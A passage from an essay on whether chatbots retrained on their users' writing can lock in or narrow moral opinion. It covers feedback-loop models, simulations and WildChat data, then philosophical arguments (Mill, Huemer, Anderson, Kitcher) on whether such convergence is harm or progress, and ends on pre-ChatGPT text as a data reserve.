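Each trip from the chatbot to its users and back multiplies the weight of old evidence by $(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2$, where $N-1$ is the number of users. Qiu and colleagues prove that if this factor is at most 1, every participant's aggregate belief converges to the true value, and if it is greater than 1, the probability of that is zero. (Their printed theorem uses the symbol for the private average, which approaches the truth in any case, but the proof concerns the aggregate belief.) They also ran 15 simulations at each of three values of the factor. Beliefs approached the truth at 0.9, approached it with too much confidence at 1.0,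 and settled on a false value in every run at 1.1.

With 100 users and one chatbot, mutual trust of 0.1 is exactly on the threshold. The table shows the results of the equation above on either side of it.

| Mutual trust | Each trip multiplies old evidence by | Weight at round 100 of evidence from rounds 51 to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 0.81 | 45% |
| 0.10 | 1.00 | 25% |
| 0.11 | 1.21 | 0.8% |

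Suppose the observations in the first 50 rounds point to 8, which favours care at home. Care homes then improve, and all later observations point to 3. With trust at 0.09 or 0.10, the group eventually moves to 3. At 0.11, the later evidence never gets more than 0.9% of the weight, however long it continues, and the group stays at about 7.96. This is lock-in in the full sense, because the group has a good reason to change its belief and doesn't.

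If the true value never changes, lock-in may do little harm. The theorem rules out converging to exactly the right answer, but it doesn't give the size of the error. At trust of 0.11, the final belief is about as accurate as one based on 21 rounds of observations. If a single observation is typically off by 3 points, the group's final answer will typically be off by less than a tenth of a point, because independent errors mostly cancel out. The error would be much larger if the early evidence misled everyone in the same way, or if trust were so high that the first few observations determined the outcome.

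With a million users, trust of just over 0.001 in each direction would be enough to cross the threshold. But Qiu and colleagues point out that people tend to trust each member of a large group less. If the chatbot treated its 100 users as a single voice, with trust of 0.01 in each, the number in the threshold would equal $\lambda_2$. Users could then cross the threshold only by giving the chatbot's belief more weight than its stated confidence called for. The risk of crossing it therefore depends heavily on whether developers treat a million similar posts as a million separate pieces of evidence.

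Qiu and colleagues extend the theorem to trust that varies between people and changes slowly, as long as the combined effect stays above the threshold. But a sharp fall in trust would end the lock-in. If mutual trust dropped from 0.11 to 0.05, each trip would keep only a quarter of the inherited confidence, and after five trips about a thousandth would remain. People would then return to their private averages, which had been following the evidence throughout. Qiu and colleagues define lock-in as irreversible, but in their equations it lasts only while people keep trusting the chatbot. Real people may find it harder to recover, because they rarely keep a separate record of what they would have believed without the chatbot.

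### A simulation with 100 agents

Qiu and colleagues also ran a text simulation of the loop, in which 100 copies of the small language model GPT-4.1 Nano played people and another copy played an expert authority. The topics came from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds: whether public discourse has become stupider since 2016, whether population decline is good for future generations, whether the *Citizens United* ruling on campaign spending was the worst thing to happen to American politics, and whether Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg failed her own ideals by not retiring after her second cancer diagnosis.

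In each round, the agents consulted the authority, which had formed its belief from theirs, and then restated their own beliefs in fewer than ten words. Another model scored each statement from 0 to 1 between two extreme positions. The agents converged in all eight runs, which varied the topic and the starting beliefs, and on all four topics they ended near 0.1 or 0.9. In the run about Ginsburg, they started in two camps with an average near 0.5 and ended close together at around 0.9.

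The extreme final views may come partly from the instructions. The researchers told the agents that the authority had expertise, and told them to take an unambiguous stance and not say "it's a complex issue". The second instruction rules out many moderate answers, although some agents moderated their views anyway. The agents may also have converged because they were all copies of one model, and the group was moving towards that model's own tendencies, as chains of retellings do. Having the agents reconsider their views repeatedly without an authority would help separate these explanations.

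The agents also received no new evidence from outside, so the simulation shows agreement forming but doesn't test whether the agents would have given up their belief for a good reason. Qiu and colleagues say that future simulations should include this test.

### What people typed to ChatGPT

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real people in a version of WildChat with 837,989 conversations between 167,062 users and GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 over about a year. A language model extracted the concepts in each conversation, such as "climate change", and software arranged them in a tree with related concepts on the same branch. The main analysis covered the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion, and left out conversations that looked automated.

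Their main measure, lineage diversity, takes two random concepts $u$ and $v$ from what users wrote and finds the smallest branch that contains both. If the whole tree has $|T|$ concepts and that branch has $|T_{uv}|$, the score is

$$1-\frac{\log E\big[\,|T|/|T_{uv}|\,\big]}{\log|T|},$$

where $E$ is the average over many pairs. The score is 1 if the concepts are all unrelated and 0 if they are identical. In a tree of a million concepts, an average ratio of 1,000 gives a score of 0.5. Unlike entropy, this measure takes account of how closely two concepts are related.

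Over the year, the diversity of value-laden concepts fell among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using GPT-3.5. The diversity of all concepts, value-laden or not, fell in both groups.

They then checked whether the trend changed when WildChat's site switched to a new model version. Most other influences on users change gradually, so a sudden bend on that date suggests that the new version caused it. On the main measure, the trend bent downwards at all three switches they could test. For the last GPT-3.5 update, several other measures showed no clear effect, and topic entropy suggested more diversity.

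Another analysis followed the most active 1% of users and adjusted for language, time and other differences. All six estimates suggested that updates reduced diversity, but only two were statistically significant, and the estimate for the main measure was not ($p=0.07$). Because the six estimates come from overlapping conversations and similar measures, their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among six separate studies would be.

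Even a clear fall in diversity wouldn't show that the loop caused it. A new version answers differently from the old one as soon as it is released, so people may start asking it different things whether or not it has learned from earlier users. Qiu and colleagues say they don't know why diversity fell after updates. They suggest a randomised experiment with a browser extension that changes what the chatbot shows people.

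The measure also tracks which topics people write about, not their views on those topics. Someone who spent a month testing every argument for and against abortion would score lower than someone who repeated one party's line on twenty issues. The WildChat results are therefore weak evidence that moral views are narrowing, and they don't test whether those views are locked in.

Nobody seems to have published a replication. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) reports that no one has yet studied the full loop, in which AI systems make people's output more similar and are then trained on it.

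### When people also talk to each other

The users Qiu and colleagues study hear only from the chatbot. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, study people who also listen to each other. Each person starts with one noisy observation, then repeatedly averages the beliefs of the people they listen to with the output of an AI system trained on everyone's beliefs. People's confidence doesn't affect the averaging, and the group always reaches agreement, with or without AI. The AI system can only change whose starting observations count most.

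In the main case that Acemoglu and colleagues study, people belong to a majority or a minority and listen mostly to their own group, so the majority's observations tend to count for too much. An AI system that updates quickly learns this distorted opinion and repeats it to everyone. They prove that below a certain updating speed, developers can weight the two groups in the training data so that the AI system improves accuracy across a wide range of networks and patterns of use. Above that speed, essentially no choice of weights achieves this.

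If the majority is four times the size of the minority and supplies more than 16/17 (about 94%) of the training weight, the group always ends up less accurate than it would without AI, at any speed. Giving the minority extra weight helps only when the groups are moderately separated. Using a separate system for each topic works better. Accuracy always improves if each system learns from the people with first-hand knowledge of its topic and those people rely on it more than others do.

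### Moral questions without a true value

All these results assume that people are trying to estimate a true value. There may be no true value for what Marta owes her father, but parts of the argument still apply to her question.

Moral views often rest on factual beliefs. A false belief about whether people with dementia suffer less in a good care home, for example, could keep a moral view in place for decades. Double-counting can also distort a purely moral view. If the chatbot learned its view from people like Marta, and she treats its agreement as a further reason to think she is right, she becomes more confident than her reasons justify. Researchers could study this distortion without assuming there is a moral truth, by comparing the group's view with the one it would reach if it counted each person's reasons once.

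The argument fails for people who don't treat agreement as evidence. Someone who believes that God commands children to care for their parents may not care how many others agree. In Qiu and colleagues' equations, such a person has zero trust in the chatbot. If half of the 100 users were like this and the chatbot still trusted everyone equally, mutual trust with the rest would have to exceed about 0.14 to cross the threshold. Others may adopt the common view just to fit in, which a theory based on evidence doesn't describe.

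The equations also assume that everyone combines beliefs by Bayes' rule. *Martingale Score* (2025), a study of how language models reason, reports mixed findings from earlier research on whether models do this with information in a prompt.

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) replaces the fixed truth with the values that work best in a society's current conditions, which may change gradually or suddenly. It doesn't claim that these values are morally right. In the paper, each person has an AI assistant with a picture of that person's values based on the past. People move towards the values that work now, but their assistants pull them back towards that picture.

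Let $w$ be how quickly people learn from their surroundings, $a$ the strength of the assistant's pull, and $\ell$ how quickly the assistant updates its picture. When conditions change at a steady rate, people are behind by

$$\frac{1}{w}\left(1+\frac{a}{\ell}\right)$$

steps' worth of change. With the researchers' default values, $w=0.05$ and $a=\ell=0.1$, the lag is 40 steps, compared with 20 without an assistant. If the assistant updated ten times more slowly, the lag would be 220.

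The same equations imply that, after a sudden change in values, people close half the gap in about 14 steps without an assistant, 25 with the default pull and 80 with a pull five times as strong. In one simulation with the strongest of these pulls, people were still far from the new values when the run ended, 120 steps after the change. People always catch up eventually in these equations, so what Tomašev and colleagues describe as being trapped is a long delay, though it could outlast a person's lifetime.

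People also kept using their assistants throughout, because their use depended on how closely the assistant agreed with them. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap. In Qiu and colleagues' equations, a loss of trust frees the group from its shared belief, and the trap would prevent that loss.

The two newer theories reach different conclusions about updating, mainly because they differ on where new information comes from. In Acemoglu and colleagues' theory, nobody learns anything new after the start, so updating can only recirculate existing opinions, and doing it fast makes an AI system less reliable. In Tomašev and colleagues' theory, people keep learning from a changing world and an assistant that updates slowly holds them back, so fast updating helps them keep up. A chatbot retrained every month might therefore help on a moral question where people's circumstances are changing,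 and do harm on one where people are mostly repeating each other and the chatbot.

### What works against lock-in

Qiu and colleagues mention fact-checking and abilities that AI systems develop without learning from people. For example, a chatbot that read the original studies of care homes could add evidence missing from its users' opinions. In their equations, though, that evidence would help only if people gave it more weight than the accumulated agreement.

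Chatbots can also weaken beliefs that people hold firmly. Tomašev and colleagues cite an experiment in which short conversations with an AI system reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, an effect that lasted at least two months. The same persuasiveness could help entrench a view if the chatbot's responses supported it.

Using several different models might slow the process. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) reports experiments in which groups of small models trained repeatedly on their own output. The best number of different models to use kept rising over as many as 20 rounds. The experiments measured how well the models predicted text, not whether they would revise a belief.

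The most direct remedy is to stop counting repeated reports as new evidence. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) tests language models trained to give less weight to reports that only pass on earlier ones. In each of three simulated rounds, the researchers added one AI report and up to three human repetitions, none with new evidence. A new piece of evidence followed. The training reduced drift and errors in the models' later beliefs by 65% to 77% on average for a Qwen model and by 79% to 91% for a Phi model.

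These simulated people repeated what they had heard, but on the web it is much harder to tell a repetition from an independent opinion, especially when people put a chatbot's view in their own words.

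## Whether moral convergence caused by AI is harm or progress

Opinion about slavery varied far more in 1800 than it does today, and hardly anyone would want that variety back. Evidence that chatbots had narrowed moral opinion would therefore not be enough to show harm. Philosophers disagree about what else is needed, and much of the disagreement is about whether a change in moral opinion counts as progress because of the view people end up with or because of how they came to hold it.

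### When agreement is evidence

One argument for harm concerns what agreement can prove:

1. Agreement among many people is evidence that they are right only to the extent that they make their mistakes independently.
2. People who adopt a model's view also adopt its mistakes.
3. So the more people adopt the model's view, the less their agreement proves.

The French mathematician Condorcet proved the result behind the first premise in 1785. Suppose 101 people answer a yes-or-no question, and each has a 60% chance of being right. If they judge independently, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If they all copy one member of the group, they will be right 60% of the time. Even a little dependence is costly. When $n$ people make equally accurate estimates and the errors of any two have a correlation of $\rho$, their average is only as good as the average of

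$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent estimates. With a correlation of 0.1, a thousand people are worth about ten, and so are a million.

A defender of convergence could reply that a good model is more reliable than most people. If it is right 90% of the time, each of the 101 people would do better to copy it than to rely on their own judgement. But the independent majority, at 98%, would do better still, so copying can improve every individual's chances of being right while lowering the group's. The majority has this advantage only if people are right more often than not. If each person had a 40% chance of being right, as may be the case in a society with a widespread prejudice, the majority would be right about 2% of the time.

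People's moral judgements were hardly independent before chatbots. In *On Liberty*, John Stuart Mill (1859) wrote that the same causes that make a man an Anglican in London would have made him a Buddhist or a Confucian in Peking. But people in London and Peking at least made different mistakes, and they could now be asking the same chatbot. Liapis and Panagopoulos cite research on why such differences are useful. Hong and Page found that groups of people who approach problems differently can outperform groups of individually more able people who think alike, and Zollman found that a temporary range of opinions keeps a community from settling on an answer too soon.

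The second premise may also fail, because chatbots adapt to their users. In *Playing with the dials of belief*, Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues (2026) think it plausible that long conversations with a chatbot will leave people in "echo chambers of one", each with beliefs that nobody else tests. Opinion would then become more varied, but the variety would provide little evidence, because each chatbot would mostly be repeating its user's view.

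### Mill's case for keeping mistaken opinions alive

Mill argues that people who never hear an unpopular opinion lose the chance to correct their mistake if the opinion is true. If it is false, they lose the clearer understanding of the truth that comes from defending that truth against it.

One can fairly object to applying the first half of Mill's argument here, because he was writing about silencing people, and a chatbot that gives Marta the usual answer silences nobody. Mill accuses people of assuming they are infallible when they decide a question for others without letting them hear the other side. A developer who trained a model never to present a certain view would come close to this, but if repeated retraining loses the view by chance, nobody has decided the question for others.

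The second half of Mill's argument applies even without censorship. He thinks that an opinion nobody disputes becomes a "dead dogma", because people forget first the reasons for it and then what it means. His example is the Christians of his day, who sincerely said that the poor are blessed but looked to their neighbours to see how far to act on it. Something similar could happen to the advice that nobody should have to sacrifice their own life for a parent. Everyone might repeat it without being able to say whether moving house or giving up every weekend counts as a sacrifice.

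Mill also wants people to hear objections from someone who believes them and argues in earnest, not in a teacher's summary with the refutation attached. A chatbot's paragraph of opposing considerations is closer to the teacher's summary. But where no real opponents exist, Mill says people should imagine them and give them the best arguments a skilful devil's advocate could find. He regretted that nothing in his time had replaced Socratic questioning, which showed people that they didn't understand opinions they had merely picked up. A chatbot could question people this way whenever they asked, though people who feel sure of a view seldom ask.

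Mill considers convergence healthy when the shared opinions are true and dangerous when they are false. He expects the number of undisputed doctrines to grow as humanity improves, and calls this narrowing of the range of opinion "inevitable and indispensable". He sees the end of debate as a drawback even when the opinion is true, but not one that outweighs the benefit of everyone recognising a truth.

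### Reforms that began with a few people

Another argument for harm is that many reforms nearly everyone now endorses began as the opinion of a few people, and a retraining loop tends to lose rare opinions first. If such a loop had been running three centuries ago, it might have lost the case against slavery before most people had heard it. Jarvis and colleagues expect new norms and movements to have trouble entering models' training data for much the same reason.

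In *How we Learned that Slavery is Wrong*, Ryrie (2015) describes how people had regarded slavery as a fact of life, a tolerable evil. That consensus broke down during the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, as some Protestants attacked slavery more and more forcefully and others began to defend it as an ideal. Opinions therefore moved further apart before they came together. A researcher who measured only the variety of opinion would have recorded an increase while abolitionists were gaining ground, partly because of new arguments for slavery.

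Most rare opinions never become reforms, and people are glad to have lost many of them. The argument needs a further premise, which is that nobody can reliably tell in advance which ones will turn out to be right. Under that kind of uncertainty, keeping a rare view available is like paying for an option. Let $p$ be the chance that the view is right, $q$ the chance that people would recognise this later if the view were still around, $B$ the benefit of correcting the mistake and $C$ the cost of keeping the view in circulation. If people couldn't otherwise recover the view, it is worth keeping when

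$$p\,q\,B > C.$$

If $p$ is 1%, $q$ is 50% and $B$ is 1,000 units of value, the view is worth keeping as long as keeping it reduces value by less than 5 units.

Preserving a variety of moral views can do serious harm. If one of those views is that some race or sex deserves fewer rights, the people it insults bear most of the harm and may see little of the benefit. The argument for preserving variety also justifies less of it than it first seems to, because an opinion that one person in a hundred holds and defends in public is about as available as one that a third of the population holds. A society could therefore keep its options open and still agree on nearly everything.

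### The case that convergence is progress

The simplest argument for progress is that losing moral diversity isn't bad in itself, because agreement against slavery or torture is an improvement and it reduces diversity. These premises show only that the loss can be worth it overall, which Mill already grants. Something bad in itself, such as the pain of an operation, can be worth accepting for the sake of something better. The premises are still enough to refute anyone who treats a fall in the number of moral views as harm without asking which views disappeared.

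A more ambitious argument treats convergence as a sign of truth. Huemer (2016), in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, defends moral realism, which he understands as the view that there are objective moral truths and people can know some of them. His argument has four steps:

1. Over recent centuries, societies nearly everywhere have moved towards liberal values, meaning the moral equality of persons, respect for the individual and opposition to gratuitous violence and coercion.
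2. The changes concern many separate issues, fit together and have gone in one direction for centuries, so they are unlikely to be random.
3. They came too fast for genetic change to explain them, and a separate economic or political cause for each issue would be a great coincidence.
4. The best explanation is that liberal values are correct and that people have slowly become better at recognising this.

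The changes he has in mind are large. Europe's murder rate fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3 today. No country was a democracy by modern standards in 1800, but about half are now. Slavery is now illegal everywhere.

*Testing Moral Progress*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, objects that moral opinions converge only if they come to vary less, and it isn't obvious that they vary less now than thousands of years ago. If they don't, opinions have drifted over time without converging. The post favors rising wealth as the explanation for the drift, since wealth changes people's values in predictable ways. Huemer considers a similar explanation and replies that the wealthy and secure aristocrats of the past were not liberal at all. But living in a rich society may affect people differently from being rich. For example, the post notes that fertility is much lower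 in rich societies, even when rich people have about as many children as anyone else. *Explaining historical moral convergence* (Hopster, 2019) argues that the historical record fits better with the view that there are no mind-independent moral truths to discover.

If Huemer is right, his theory gives some support to learning morality from a chatbot. He points out that he knows the Earth is about 4.5 billion years old without having seen the evidence, because he trusts a culture that worked out its age by a reliable method. In the same way, people can know that slavery is wrong because their culture taught them, provided the culture reached that view by a reliable process. A person who learned it from a model trained on that culture's writing would presumably know it too.

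The reliable process, however, depends on people who disagree with their society. Huemer thinks few people can see far beyond the norms they grew up with, but some can see a little way. John Locke, for example, argued for tolerating other religions but still refused to tolerate atheists. Once people had accepted his position, a later generation could extend it. Such reformers tend to succeed because they argue better than their opponents and because many are writers, teachers or leaders. A retraining loop could mean that fewer such reformers are read. Models might then pass on the results of past moral progress very efficiently while slowing the process that produced them.

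The last argument for progress is that models spread considered views and weaken cruel ones. The loss of toxic language in the retelling chains and the chatbot conversations that weakened belief in conspiracy theories are some evidence for this. But models' skill at persuasion would work just as well for a cruel view. Morrin and colleagues cite debates in which GPT-4, given basic facts about its opponent, was more persuasive than a human debater about 64% of the time.

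People can also express cruel views politely. In *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson*, a 2018 podcast interview from the Prindle Institute for Ethics, the philosopher describes many volumes in which slaveholders argued that enslaved people were content and better treated than wage workers in the North. Such writing could easily get a low toxicity score.

### What makes a moral change progress

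In *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, Buchanan and Powell give a reason not to judge a convergence by comparing it with a list of correct moral opinions, even though that would be the easiest method. People are fallible about what morality requires, so Buchanan and Powell distrust any theory that fixes the content of progress in advance. They also recognise several kinds of progress that don't reduce to one. A realist can accept this, since a right answer can exist without anyone having found it.

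Buchanan and Powell call inclusive morality, which extends moral concern beyond one's own group, a "luxury good" because it is likely to be widespread and stable only in very favourable conditions. They add that its gains can erode if harsh conditions return, or if many people come to believe they have returned. So a view may not last even if nearly everyone holds it. If food ran short, people who had only repeated that strangers deserve equal concern would probably drop the idea sooner than people who knew why they believed it.

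Anderson (2023), in *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*, asks how anyone can tell that a change in norms is progress without assuming their preferred answer. She proposes examining how the change happened. If people changed their minds because they learned something, there is reason to think the new norm is better. She says people can learn by reducing bias or by running "experiments in living", in which they try out a norm and find out what it does to them.

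Condorcet's record shows why argument may not be enough. In the Prindle Institute for Ethics interview, Anderson explains that Condorcet thought slavery violated people's rights but feared that sudden abolition would wreck the economy and ruin slaveholders. He proposed gradual abolition, which would have kept most people then being born into slavery enslaved for decades. Yet he demanded equal rights for women immediately. Anderson takes the difference as evidence of bias. Philosophers who shared this bias could have voted independently on his proposal and still reached a poor verdict, because none of them would have been enslaved during the delay.

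Enslaved people supplied much of the missing evidence. They continually fled north, while free workers did not go south and ask to be enslaved. They also broke tools, left plantations without permission and wrote about what had happened to them. Anderson holds that moral principles are those people can "will together", so she counts each act of resistance as evidence that slavery isn't such a principle. She compares resistance to the double-blind trial in medicine, because both correct for a known bias and so make the result more trustworthy, though not certain.

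After abolition, people also learned more about what freedom required. *The Quest for Free Labor* (Anderson 2014) compares how Haiti, Jamaica and the United States worked out what free labour would mean in practice. Freed people contested the terms, and in each case they won more freedom than the abstract arguments of many white abolitionists would have given them. A model trained on everything the abolitionists had written could have produced excellent arguments against slavery, but it would have been worse at describing what freedom required, because the people who knew best had not yet had the chance to publish their views.

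Protest doesn't always serve good causes. White Southerners organised and marched to keep schools segregated. Anderson can answer that protest corrects bias when it comes from people who live under a rule that the powerful made. That answer works for slavery, but it is less helpful when both sides are weak, as when an exhausted daughter and her frail father each have a complaint about what she owes him.

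*Prospects for pure procedural moral progress* (2023) examines the idea that the right process makes a change progress, which is a bolder claim than that the process indicates progress. Its test case is the philosopher Philip Kitcher's proposal for a conversation among everyone a norm might affect, in which participants are as well informed as possible and treat each other with sympathy and as equals. To identify the right process, the paper suggests studying changes that people are already confident were progress, such as abolition. This approach still relies on judgements about outcomes, but only in settled cases, which can then help with disputed ones.

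Kitcher's conversation works poorly when the people whom a norm restricts have come to accept it, because nobody complains. He calls this false consciousness and gives the example of women who accepted a narrow role, so that even sympathetic men could conclude that nothing was wrong. A chatbot that described caring for parents as a daughter's natural gift might have the same effect. Kitcher proposes that societies review their restrictions periodically, even when no one objects.

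### Two countries with the same opinion

In two hypothetical countries, Arland and Copia, people have long believed that an unmarried daughter should give up her job to nurse a parent. Later, 95% of people in each country say that all the children should share the care.

In Arland, daughters wrote about lost wages, and some refused to move home. Sons objected that they lived too far away. Parents complained that they would be passed from house to house. A few towns tried rotas and found that the parents were right to object. They then let parents choose where to live, and relatives who couldn't help paid those who did. In Copia, nearly everyone asked the same chatbot and repeated its answer.

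A daughter who keeps her job is equally well off in either country. Copia may even come out ahead, because if it changed in two years and Arland took thirty, it spared a generation of daughters. Anderson criticises gradual emancipation for neglecting the people who had to wait, and the same reasoning favours a quick change here.

The agreement is better evidence in Arland, even though its people spent years persuading one another and so didn't judge independently either. They passed on reasons, which other people could check and reject, while the people of Copia passed on a verdict. Copia's 95% agreement looks like the judgement of a nation, but it is only about as strong as evidence as the chatbot's opinion alone. Mill would also find the people of Copia less able to explain their view, since they have never heard a parent object to it.

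Now suppose the chatbot learned its answer from Arland's debates and explains the reasons, and people in Copia understand and repeat those reasons. By Huemer's reasoning about the age of the Earth, they may well know that the children should share the care. They are in much the same position as Arland's grandchildren, who will also learn the view from others without having argued for it. So copying alone can't be what is wrong with Copia's convergence.

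A problem remains because nobody has asked the people of Copia whether Arland's answer suits them. Perhaps most of their sons work abroad, or parents there dread living with a son-in-law. The answer might need changes that only the people of Copia could point out, and the country has had no practice in listening to them.

### When the shared opinion is mistaken

Suppose instead that both countries come to agree that people in the early stages of dementia should have no say in where they live, because having to choose upsets them. Suppose too that this is a mistake, because many of these people can choose sensibly and suffer more when others decide, but that almost no one in either country suspects it.

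Several of the arguments that convergence is progress now fail. The example of slavery doesn't help, because it starts from a view everyone already knows is correct. The chatbot's kind and reasonable tone makes the mistake easier to accept. Arland's debate could have led to the same mistake if people with dementia took no part in it, or had come to believe that they couldn't be trusted to choose.

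The countries do differ in how likely they are to discover a mistake. Suppose each has a 20% chance of adopting a wrong view, and correct views last. In Arland, complaints and local trials give a wrong view a 30% chance of being overturned each decade, while in Copia the chance is 3%. After fifty years, the chance of still holding a wrong view is about 3% in Arland and 17% in Copia. A society that copies may therefore be no more likely to adopt a wrong view, but much more likely to keep it. If people's trust in the chatbot were above the threshold for lock-in, Copia's chance of correction would be close to zero.

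A good enough model could make up for this. If Copia's chatbot had only a 3% chance of being wrong at the start, Copia would end up slightly better off than Arland. But people in Copia could check that figure only by doing the kind of thing that people in Arland do.

### Realists, constructivists and relativists

For a realist, the first example is progress in both countries and the second is a mistake in both, however people arrived at their opinions. How they arrived at them still matters, because it is evidence of whether the opinions are true and affects whether people will correct a mistake. Realists needn't share Huemer's confidence that history is heading towards the truth. A realist who doubts this would have more reason to fear convergence, because if there is a moral truth, people could converge on a false view.

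Constructivists hold that a moral principle is correct because people would accept it under suitable conditions. Their judgement of Copia depends on whether people have to actually accept the principle. In Kitcher's proposal, a solution is justified if everyone affected *would* endorse it in an ideal conversation. Copia's view could pass this test without debate, though its people would have no good way of knowing this. But *Prospects for pure procedural moral progress* reads Kitcher as saying that a change is progress because of the conversation that produced it, and on that reading Copia has made no progress. The paper leaves open whether any theory of this kind can succeed. One obstacle is explaining why people have a duty to make moral progress if nothing outside the process makes one norm better than another.

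Relativism, the view that moral claims are true or false only relative to a society's norms, gives its supporters no particular reason to defend moral diversity, though people often expect them to. If each society's norms are right for that society, a single set of norms would be right for a world that had come to share it. A relativist can still object to convergence in Copia if its people believe that families should settle moral questions by talking to their elders, because letting a chatbot settle them violates that norm. The objection lapses once the people of Copia accept the chatbot as an authority, so a relativist can criticise this kind of convergence while it is happening but not afterwards.

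The model that Vicario and colleagues tested mostly gave answers about divorce and homosexuality that are typical of rich Western countries, even when it answered in the languages of other countries. A liberal realist such as Huemer may see this as the spread of a correct view. A constructivist would want to know whether people in those other countries would accept that view after a fair debate that included the gay and divorced people among them. A relativist would say that the model had got those countries' morality wrong.

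### Complaints without anger

Anderson's account of progress relies on complaints, and writing assistants tend to make people seem less angry. Anger may carry information, since on one view that Huemer mentions, feeling angry is partly feeling that someone has committed an injustice. If an assistant changes "I'm furious that my brother left all this to me" to "It has been hard managing on my own," it replaces an accusation with a description of a hardship that may be no one's fault. Neither the brother nor a later model will learn from the new sentence that he did anything wrong.

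In the Prindle Institute for Ethics interview, Anderson argues that powerful people need others to rebuke them, because they tend to assume that the rules suit everyone. A softened complaint makes that assumption easier to keep. Liapis and Panagopoulos also warn of a loss of hermeneutical resources, the shared words and concepts that people use to make sense of their experience. If accounts of being exploited by one's family all become accounts of burnout, a daughter whose family exploits her may find it harder to see that she has been wronged.

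Anger can be badly mistaken, though. Mill thought the high priest who tore his robes at Jesus's supposed blasphemy was probably as sincere as any respectable man of Mill's own day. Outrage shows that someone believes a wrong has occurred, which is some evidence that it has, and stronger evidence when the angry person is the one affected. A calm complaint may also achieve more than an angry one. Röttger and colleagues found AI-assisted paragraphs slightly more persuasive, so a daughter who wants the law changed may benefit from letting a model tidy her letter.

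Much therefore depends on what the edit removes. Removing insults loses little if the letter still states who did what to whom and that it was wrong. Morrin and colleagues ask the related question of whose perspectives AI systems amplify and whose they smooth over. An assistant that softened everyone's writing equally would still remove the most from the writing of people who have the most to be angry about.

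### Telling good convergence from bad

These arguments suggest some ways to judge a convergence without first deciding whether the shared opinion is correct.

| Sign of a good convergence | How someone could check |
|---|---|
| People who bear the cost of the norm helped to shape it | See whether the norm changed after they objected |
| People with different interests and sources of information agree | Compare people who rely on one chatbot with people who use another or none |
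| People understand the case against their view | Have them write it, and ask real opponents whether they recognise it |
| Some people have lived by the norm | Look at places that adopted it early, and at who left or refused to comply |
| People would change their minds for a good reason | Give them sound evidence against the view and measure the response |
| Complaints still reach people who can act on them | Follow complaints from first draft to reply, and review the norm even if there are none |

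The agreement that slavery is wrong shows most of these signs. Enslaved people resisted and testified, freed people helped to decide what came next, and countries with very different histories reached the same conclusion. The agreement does less well on understanding the opposing case, since few people today could state a slaveholder's argument in a form a slaveholder would recognise. Mill would regret this, but it gives little reason to doubt that slavery is wrong. The signs therefore need to be weighed together, because a convergence can lack one without being suspect.

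Participation is the most important sign in Anderson's account and the hardest to apply widely. Animals, infants and people not yet born can't join a debate, so others have to speak for them. If more people came to agree that factory farming is wrong, they would have done so without the animals' participation, through no fault of their own. The animals' responses, such as signs of pain or attempts to escape, would have to provide some of the evidence that people give through testimony.

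A convergence that fails most of these checks may still have made people's lives better. If a chatbot persuaded a country's parents to stop beating their children, the new norm should stay in place even if the country never properly debated it. People there would still have good reason to ask the questions they had skipped, starting with what the children say about how their parents treat them now.

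## Text from before chatbots as a limited record of human moral opinion

Moral writing from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 is free of chatbot influence. Some researchers and publishers want to protect this text as a reserve for training later models. A reserve would keep views that might be lost through repeated training on AI-shaped writing, and researchers could compare newer writing with it. But it would hold only the opinions that people wrote down and someone kept, and it would get more out of date every year.

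### The comparison with steel

Nuclear explosions from 1945 onwards released radioactive dust into the air, and steel made afterwards picked up traces of it. These traces interfere with very sensitive radiation detectors, so their builders have sometimes used older steel. Pant (2025), in *The New Pre-Nuclear Steel*, describes a shielded room in Washington State that contains steel from the hull of the battleship USS Indiana. Futurism's *Sloppy Seconds* quotes the Cambridge researcher Maurice Chiodo, who compares training data to this steel and calls everything from before the cutoff "safe, fine, clean" and everything after it "dirty".

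In *Model Collapse and the Right to Uncontaminated Human-Generated Data*, Burden, Chiodo and colleagues turn the comparison into a legal proposal. Companies that collected web text before 2022 have an advantage that newcomers may be unable to buy. Burden and colleagues suggest requiring these companies to share the data with anyone who can show they need it. An international organisation could hold the collections, charge developers for commercial use and pass some of the money to the main contributors, much as some treaties share the benefits of genetic resources. European competition law is a poor substitute, because a newcomer would have to prove that the company holding the data dominates its market and has no good reason to refuse access. The company could also cite copyright or privacy as grounds for refusing.

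Email and messaging companies also hold large private collections of text. These may contain franker moral argument than the public web, since a family is likely to discuss a father's care more openly in messages than on a forum. Burden and colleagues mention federated learning for sensitive data, in which a model trains on a collection where it is stored, so nobody hands over a copy. This protects the files, but it doesn't settle whether the family, who wrote the messages to each other, agreed to their use in training.

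### Where the comparison fails

The web already contained machine-made text before 2022, including plenty of machine translation and spam. Pant points out that the Associated Press was publishing automated reports on company earnings by 2015. This probably matters less for moral opinion than for financial news, because the older programs could hardly compose a moral argument. But a bad translation could still give a religious ruling a meaning its author never intended.

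*LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) reports that, in two large collections of web text, a detector's estimated probability of AI writing was flat until ChatGPT's release and then rose sharply. But vocabulary, grammar and subject matter had already been shifting for years, so even the older text doesn't record a single stable state of opinion.

People also kept writing after 2022. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 24% of web pages contained AI text in August 2026, which leaves about 76% without it, or 88% on the best-linked sites. Similarly, steelmakers can produce new low-background steel, and Pant cites a 2016 paper about a detector that used some. But pages without AI text are a shrinking share of the web. The share with AI text grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025 and by 8.1 points a year after that. At the later rate, half of all pages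 would contain AI text by about the end of 2029.

The comparison is too optimistic in one respect, because an instrument can measure the radioactivity of steel but nothing can measure whether a chatbot influenced the opinion on a page. If a chatbot persuaded Marta and she later wrote a post entirely in her own words, her post would count among the 76%. A reliable date before ChatGPT is better evidence, because it rules out nearly all such influence as well as nearly all chatbot wording.

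### How large the reserve is

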